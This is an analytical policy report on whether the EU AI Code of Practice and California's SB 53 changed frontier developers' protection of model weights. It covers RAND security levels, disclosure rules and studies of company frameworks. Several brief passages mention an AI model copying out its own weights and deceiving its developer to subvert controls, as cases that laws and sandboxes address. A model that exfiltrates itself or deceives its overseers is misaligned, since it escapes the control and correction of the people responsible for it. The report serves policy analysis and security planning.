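# Did legal duties change how frontier AI developers protect their model weights?

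## What do the EU Code and SB 53 require for model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Two recent legal instruments cover how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, protect their weights from theft. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) dates from July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026.

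Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code commit to a list of protections, while SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a description of their own protections and follow it. Neither measures how hard a developer's weights are to steal. A law can therefore change a developer's written policies without changing its practices, and even if its practices change, they may not stop a determined thief.

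### Weights, thieves and the RAND levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explained why thieves would target the weights. Training is the expensive part of building a model, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy, and the theft cannot be reversed. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had already leaked permanently, and cited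 press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few employees need full read access to them. The insights behind a training method are in code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some can leak in a short conversation.

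For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It catalogued 38 ways to obtain model weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the corresponding class, and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

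| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
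| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed on the last two. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since made a first attempt at detailed requirements for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, proposed a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo also warned that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

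RAND described the lists of controls for its security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". This caveat became relevant when the Code's drafters had to decide whether to use the lists as one.

### Commitment 6 of the Code

The Code rests on Article 55(1) of the AI Act, a binding rule that requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, written by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the European Commission, addresses this in Commitment 6. Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" throughout a model's life, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release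 stay acceptable. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a Security Goal, which "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The company writes the goal itself, but it must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The word "including" introduces this list, and the glossary defines it as marking a minimum. The glossary also describes the outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insiders include senior managers, planted spies and the AI model itself, if it copies its own weights out.

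The Code's minimum list of attackers does not include states. A signatory must protect against them only if it counts them among the "expected" attackers, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. This is probably the signatory's largest area of discretion under the commitment, since protecting against states rather than criminals means moving from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale.

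The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The final chapter dropped the label but kept much the same attackers: organised non-state outsiders and insiders, which RAND groups together at SL3. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory tells the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how far its protections align with international standards or "other relevant guidance (such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report)". A company can therefore satisfy the Code without naming a RAND level, and outsiders have no fixed label to hold it to.

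Measure 6.2 turns from the attacker to the defences. Signatories implement mitigations that meet their goal, among them those in Appendix 4, which has five parts:

- Appendix 4.1 covers the company's ordinary network, with controls such as multi-factor authentication, filters against phishing emails, rules on removable media and regular software patches.
- Appendix 4.2 covers the unreleased weights themselves. The signatory keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security. While the model runs, it uses confidential computing "as appropriate", meaning hardware that seals off the data in use from the rest of the machine.
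- Appendix 4.3 covers the software through which people and programs reach the weights. Only the people and software that need access get it, the company rechecks that list at least every six months, and it limits the rate of output so that nobody can drain the weights quickly.
- Appendix 4.4 covers insiders, with background checks on staff who could read or alter the weights, training in how to spot insider threats, and sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out.
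- Appendix 4.5 covers assurance, the checking of all the rest. It calls for frequent red-teaming (mock attacks by the company's own or hired testers), bug bounties, integrity tests of personnel and a team that responds to intrusion alerts. Independent outside reviews come in if internal expertise is inadequate.

These controls span four RAND security levels. RAND's benchmark lists multi-factor authentication at SL1, bug bounties at SL2, the network standard 802.1x (which Appendix 4.1 names) at SL3, and confidential computing and integrity testing at SL4. In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing not yet ready for production use, which may explain why the Code requires it only "as appropriate".

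Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a default control. Signatories must meet the objective, but if the default does not suit their digital infrastructure, they may use another measure that achieves the same objective, provided they justify the substitution to the AI Office. For example, the objective of the first entry in Appendix 4.2 is accountability over all stored copies of the weights, and the default control is the register. A company could track its copies by other means, but it would still have to track them. Signatories may also phase in the controls as their models become more capable.

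Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. As downloadable models improve, older closed models become exempt too. Commitment 6 sets no benchmark for the comparison, so the developer has to argue that its model is less capable.

### The weight clause in SB 53

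SB 53 addresses model weights through a publication requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives the enacted text. The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training and helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The weight clause applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

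Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on how it manages catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics on which the framework must describe the developer's approach. The seventh is how it uses cybersecurity to prevent anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The statute does not specify which attackers the practices must stop, which controls they must include or which RAND level they must meet. The first topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the law again requires only a description and does not say which standards to use. The analysis available to legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not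 prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

SB 53 regulates what developers do as well as what they publish. It requires a developer to comply with its own framework, though the developer decides what that framework requires. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a company announces that it protects its weights against opportunistic hackers but does nothing to stop its own employees from copying them. An honest description of this arrangement meets SB 53's requirement to tell the public how the company approaches the topic, so the company would violate the weight clause only by doing less than it described. If it had signed the Code, it would already be in breach of Commitment 6, because the Security Goal must cover insiders and Appendix 4.4 lists protections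 against them. If the company instead promised in its framework to meet SL4 but delivered SL3, it would violate SB 53, but it might still comply with the Code if criminals and insiders were the only attackers it had reason to expect and its Security Goal covered no others.

This kind of duty gives developers a reason to promise less, because the state can enforce each specific commitment in a framework, while a vague one is hard to break. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks. The statute also makes it easier to see when a developer weakens its commitments, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Which of these pressures is stronger is an empirical question.

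The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry norm, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. By the legislature's account, then, much of what SB 53 requires predated it.

### What the public can see

The Code produces more information than SB 53, and most of it goes to the regulator. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 7.7, they also submit a Model Report by the time they release a model, with no redactions except those required by national security laws. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and submits an interim report. On weights, the Model Report contains the Security Goal, all the mitigations, an explanation of how they meet the goal, and the reasons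 for any substitution. It also includes any available reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

Measure 10.2 of the EU Code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their security or expose sensitive commercial information. A reader might learn that a company restricts access to its weights, but not whether it uses the default controls or its own replacements.

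In California, the developer must publish the framework itself. It may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. For each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the steps it took to fulfil its framework. It sends summaries of risks from the internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

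This makes the effect of the two instruments hard to trace. California's rules create a dated public record of what developers write, but developers can redact the security details. The AI Office holds the better evidence of what developers do.

### Which thefts a developer must report

If a criminal group copied an unreleased model and did nothing visible with it, a signatory of the Code would still have to tell the AI Office. Measure 9.3 counts the exfiltration of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, for which a company must file a first report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. Reasonable suspicion is enough. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The drafting is a little loose, since "involvement of their model" fits an attack that uses a model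 better than the theft of one. But Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration in the glossary to cover access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor" as well as by the model, so the natural reading seems to include theft.

SB 53 would not require a report of the same theft. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorised access to model weights, their modification or their exfiltration only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee's analysis lists this limit among the concessions to the bill's opponents, who got some incident categories narrowed to incidents that cause actual harm.

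Two other parts of the definition could cover some thefts. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, where the statute's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The other requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part might well cover a model that used deception to take its own weights out of the developer's systems, but it would not cover theft by a person.

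The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a broader definition that also covers theft of weights resulting in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected when they raise concerns, but it does not expand what the company must report.

### Who must comply, and since when

SB 53 binds every company that meets its compute and revenue tests, while the Code binds only companies that sign it. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. That chapter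 contains Commitment 6, so xAI has the same commitment on weights as the full signatories.

For many of the smaller signatories, signing the Code has little bearing on weights. In a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. The AI Act presumes that a model falls under these rules once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold within a few years.

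Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews (2025), the company complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code would hold back innovation. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, Article 55(1) of the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider outside the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta avoided the Code's particular list of controls and reports, but it gave up the legal certainty that comes with signing and has to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangements are good enough. Even for signatories, the chapter's opening pages state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The FAQ also says that signatories may need time to implement the Code in full, and gives the Commitment 6 measures as its example.

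The maximum penalties differ greatly. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill had allowed $10 million. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission imposes these fines for breaches of the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity whether or not a company has signed the Code. A signatory that neglects the Code's Appendix 4 risks a fine because it may have breached that duty.

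The main dates are these:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 11 March 2025: the drafters present the version of the Code with the SL3 floor, a date given in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).
- July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties begin for newly released general-purpose models. Enforcement waits another year, a grace period that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as time for providers to work with the AI Office.
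- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes Chapter 138 of the year's statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- June 2026: the European Parliament adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin.
- 1 January 2027: the first annual summary of critical safety incidents falls due from California's Office of Emergency Services.

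The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but left the timetable for model providers unchanged. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the high-risk rules were postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that Brussels had mainly gained time. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The EU duty to protect weights therefore applied for a year before anyone could enforce it, whereas California's duty to publish and the penalty for failing to do so took effect on the same day.

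## What had developers promised before the duties applied?

In July 2023, two years before the EU's security duty began, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the US government that they would protect their model weights. The promise was one of eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Most large developers later repeated it at an international summit and wrote about weight security in their own frameworks. A change can therefore be credited to the EU Code or SB 53 only if it goes beyond what developers had already promised.

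### The White House pledge

The seven companies agreed to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also agreed to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, and run an insider threat detection programme as strong as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets.

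All of these points reappear in Appendix 4 of the EU Code. But the pledge named no attackers other than insiders, didn't require developers to test their defences, and provided no way for anyone to check them. The Code later filled some of these gaps, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code's approach as an ongoing duty scaled to risk.

The pledge also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The government changed the test for these companies so that the pledge covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, even if other companies had more powerful ones. Apple signed in July 2024.

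Officials singled out weights for security reasons, and were urging developers to protect them well before any law required it. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. According to the White House adviser Anne Neuberger, the government had already briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity.

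### Seoul and the first frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed a second set of voluntary commitments. The signatories included most of the largest American developers, along with Mistral AI, xAI, Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the White House promise on weights almost word for word.

Each organisation also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the organisation would stay below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the organisation would not develop or deploy the model. The organisations promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments,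 except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and not every company kept them. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, keeps an undated list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes 12 companies with a published framework. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

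METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 companies with a framework included weight security in it, all except Naver. Only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, even though most frameworks are based on them.

METR's count dates from December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duties began and three months after California enacted SB 53. Some of the frameworks it covers were revised versions, so it doesn't reliably show what developers had promised before the law. When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, every one it studied already included a commitment to secure weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. That was a year before the EU duty applied, though few companies had a framework then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025)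 found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025.

### How much evidence the companies published

A developer's promise to protect its weights does not show that it protected them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what each of the 16 White House signatories had published to show that it was keeping its commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the White House text, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

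Three indicators covered weight security. To earn credit, a company had to describe controls specific to model weights. General statements about cloud security did not count, nor did limits on access to code or data.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
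| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| The ten others | No | No | No | 0% |

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, which is 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which received full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Scoring Palantir at zero brings the average to 17 per cent. Both figures are well below the next lowest average, 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average across all indicators was 53 per cent.

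The low average partly reflects who signed. Wang and colleagues observed that a pledge on model weights made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. The pledge also covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Stability AI and Meta, which both scored zero, had released the weights of their flagship models for anyone to download. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 44 per cent even with Meta's zero included, so on average they had documented less than half of what they had promised. Their average is a better baseline for the companies the new laws were mainly written for.

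The score measures disclosure. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, but had never promised to publish their security arrangements. A company could have guarded its weights closely and still scored zero, and it might have had good reason not to publish details that could help an attacker. Salesforce, for example, sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but got no point because the researchers found no clear sign that it used such a programme for its own AI systems. Anthropic missed the point on access because its policy described tools for managing access without linking them specifically to model weights. Both companies may have missed these points because of how a document was worded.

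High scores are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI earned its point on access by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. An outsider can learn from the description that the service exists, but not whether it would stop a determined employee.

The study is better evidence on the narrower question of whether companies could have said more without weakening their defences. For each of the three indicators, at least one company other than Palantir had published enough to satisfy it, so some disclosure was evidently compatible with running a secure business. Wang and colleagues concluded that the others could probably follow at little or no cost. A publication law such as SB 53 might close this gap in disclosure, which would raise the scores whether or not security improved.

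Companies also disclosed more when researchers asked them to. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that 8 of 13 companies described measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their flagship model's weights. They attributed the improvement on the earlier study to their own index, which invites companies to submit reports and respond to draft scores. The two results are not directly comparable, since only six companies appear in both and the index used one indicator where the earlier study used three. The exchanges with companies also ran from April to September 2025, when the Commission published the Code and the EU duty began, so the law may have influenced some companies' answers. Even so, a request from academics, backed only by a public ranking, seems to have produced new disclosures about weight security, which means the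 law did not necessarily cause later increases in disclosure.

There is even less evidence about how secure the weights actually were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that protection varied across the industry and might not be enough against sophisticated attackers. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted were cases in which weights escaped their developers' control, which can happen without a theft. Because there were no known thefts before the duties applied, an absence of thefts afterwards would be weak evidence that the law worked. Thefts could also go unnoticed or unreported.

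### What was left for the law to add

Eleven of the 12 frameworks, all but Naver's, already included weight security, so neither instrument could do much to get companies with frameworks to add the subject. A study that checked only whether frameworks mention weight security would find almost no legal effect, however much the law had changed their content.

The law had more room to change what companies without a framework did. Mistral and IBM both signed the Code, and METR listed both among the Seoul signatories that had no framework for severe risks. If either provides a model that falls under the Code's safety chapter, it has to write a framework and a Security Goal. The law could then be the reason the company addresses weight security at all. A new framework would be fairly good evidence of a legal effect, because the company had not written one by the Seoul deadline.

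Some frameworks also lacked detail. Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to security levels modelled on RAND's, but Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The coding company Magic promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but only once its models showed dangerous skills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that passage zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained nothing measurable.

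Neither SB 53 nor the Code would likely have fixed this fault. SB 53 lets developers decide how much detail to give. The Code's Security Goal comes closer, but the Code does not require developers to measure the probability that their defences will hold.

The clearest difference between the earlier promises and the legal duties was enforcement. Before the duties applied, a developer could miss the Seoul deadline, or rewrite or ignore its own framework, and face nothing worse than criticism. SB 53 let the state enforce what the developer had written, and the Code gave a regulator a list of controls to ask about. A framework could therefore become enforceable on 1 January 2026 without any change in its wording, which is a reason not to judge the law only by what developers wrote.

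### Did developers write early because they expected a law?

The law may have influenced these promises before its duties applied, which this section has not accounted for so far. If a developer wrote about weight security in 2024 because it expected a legal duty in 2025, a comparison of before and after the duty applied would miss that part of the law's effect.

The companies knew that regulation was likely. The White House described the July 2023 commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The European Parliament had voted a month earlier for an AI Act that would cover their models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, while the Seoul signatories were preparing their frameworks, and from March 2025 any developer could read a draft Code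 that set SL3 as the minimum security level.

The timing fits other explanations equally well. Bengio and colleagues reported that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. The Code took shape that year, but the Paris deadline that most of these companies had accepted in Seoul also fell in 2025. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which made binding federal rules less likely, yet the number of frameworks kept growing. This is some evidence that companies were not anticipating federal law, though they may have been anticipating European or Californian law, which was becoming more likely at the same time.

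A resemblance between the frameworks and the law does not show which came first. The Code's drafters could draw on published frameworks and on RAND's report, and SB 53's findings treat frameworks as existing practice. Where a developer's framework matches the Code, the developer may have followed a draft of the Code, or the drafters may have borrowed from the framework.

Companies could also have weakened their promises in anticipation of the duties, because a company that expects its framework to become enforceable has a motive to remove the most demanding commitments first. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that would look like a voluntary change. The White House pledge was to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so a company could argue that SB 53 had replaced it, even though SB 53 does not require the insider-threat programme that the pledge did.

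The choice of baseline therefore affects the answer. A comparison that starts when the duties began leaves out anything developers did in advance, so it probably understates the law's influence on what they wrote. Starting in July 2023 would include those early changes, but it would also mix the law's influence with the effects of the Seoul deadline, the warnings about Chinese theft and two years of more capable models. On the published record, the voluntary commitments explain the spread of the topic at least as well as the coming law does, since they explicitly included it and set a date. The coming law seems more likely to have influenced the details developers chose in 2025, once they had a draft of the Code to work from.

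## How did the published frameworks change?

Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote the security parts of their frameworks after the EU duty began, and OpenAI published a second framework written for regulators. OpenAI and xAI now cite the new laws by name, while Google does not, although some of its new wording matches the laws. Google's framework included RAND security levels before the Code was final, and none of the three companies claims to have reached any of those levels.

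### Five tests of the text

Five yes-or-no tests make the documents easier to compare: whether the developer names the attackers it guards against, names a security level, lists controls for its weights, commits to outside testing of its security, and cites SB 53 or the Code.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* six months before the EU duty began (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 came out after the Code but a week before SB 53 became law (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 followed seven months later (Google DeepMind, 2026). xAI wrote its December framework to comply with SB 53 (xAI, 2025), then rebuilt it around the Code (xAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws.

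| Document | Date | Names attackers | Names a level | Lists controls | Outside security testing | Cites the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | SB 53 |
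| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (audit) | The Code |
| OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | Insiders only | No | Yes | Yes | Both |

A "yes" means only that the company wrote something on the subject. Google's first two versions get a "no" on attackers because readers have to infer the attackers from the RAND levels. Every Google version gets a "no" on outside testing because Google reports penetration tests of its infrastructure but does not say that outsiders run them, and its plans for external evaluators concern what its models can do.

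Only Google has versions in the table from both before and after the EU duty, so only its rows allow a direct comparison. Google went from one "yes" to three. OpenAI has a single row because its new document did not replace its older framework. That row records what OpenAI wrote for regulators, which may include controls already in the older framework.

All three companies published the newest versions of their frameworks in the four months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. SB 53 had been in force since January, so the timing fits the European date better than the Californian one.

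### Google's security levels came before the Code

Google's framework recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) listed these levels among the main updates when it announced version 2.0. The announcement came five months before the final Code and five weeks before the drafters presented the version with SL3 as a minimum. Google may have expected a European rule on security, but it had no legal duty to name a level, and neither final instrument created such a duty.

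| What the model can do | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with serious cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Accelerate AI research | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

The one increase is to "Security Level 2+", which Google defined itself by adding to RAND's SL2 measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind says these measures may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, mock attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups, and staff who respond to incidents around the clock. RAND's scale places criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in SL3. Google has therefore moved towards defending against SL3 attackers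 without adopting SL3 itself.

Google's reasons for stopping there differ by threshold. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to have an SL3 attacker's ability to steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but judges that higher levels are probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate their work too and society could adapt.

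That second judgement could matter because Google, as a signatory to the Code, must protect against every attacker it expects. If Google expects states to be interested in a model, the AI Office could ask why Google recommends a security level designed for other attackers. Google may have answered this in the fuller documents it gives the AI Office.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, with a key that marks which clauses derive from the Code and which from SB 53. It calls for SL3 once a model can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither this threshold nor its safeguards, and that the template is not a METR recommendation. A developer can therefore name SL3 for dangerous hacking ability and comply with the Code, but the Code does not require it to choose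 SL3.

The labels SL3 and SL4 stayed the same, but the threshold for SL3 changed. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. By version 3.1, the model had to have been used that way already, and the example had been removed. A model that could double the pace of research but had not yet done so would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one.

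Google recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt this level, because it expects little benefit to society if only one company does. This is reasonable, since a thief will go to the least protected company with a comparable model. But the condition makes it hard to hold Google to the recommendation, because competitors may never agree to adopt SL4.

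All these levels are recommendations, and Google follows RAND's goals for each level rather than RAND's lists of controls. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google may accept a model's risk without the recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. In its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI found that several companies had clauses setting standards by reference to competitors, and warned that such standards could weaken across the industry over time.

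### Google's wording moved towards the laws

Google did not mention regulation when it explained its revisions. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 3.0 sharpened its thresholds and described its risk assessments in more detail. According to the change log of version 3.1, the purpose of SL2+ is to protect against non-state actors and insiders. That version refers to a law only indirectly, in a footnote that links to Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53.

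Google DeepMind gave its first examples of security controls in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published about ten weeks after the Code. One was "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is also the title of Appendix 4.3 of the Code. Nothing like it appears in version 2.0, and the phrase is so particular that Google very probably took it from the Code.

A second match appeared in Google DeepMind's framework after SB 53 became law. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 describe security measures as a way to stop weights from leaving the company. Version 3.1 adds "unauthorized modification" in several places, which brings the text into line with SB 53's clause on altering and transferring weights. Google also wrote that its security measures protect against a model that copies itself out of the company, which the Code counts as an insider threat. SL2+ covers the same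 insiders and non-state outsiders as the Code's minimum list.

Each of these additions could have another explanation, since security teams worried about tampering and insiders long before 2025 and RAND's report had already covered both. Together, the additions make it likely that someone at Google consulted the two laws when editing the framework. They are much weaker evidence that Google's security changed, because a company of its size surely managed access to its weights before it mentioned access management in a framework.

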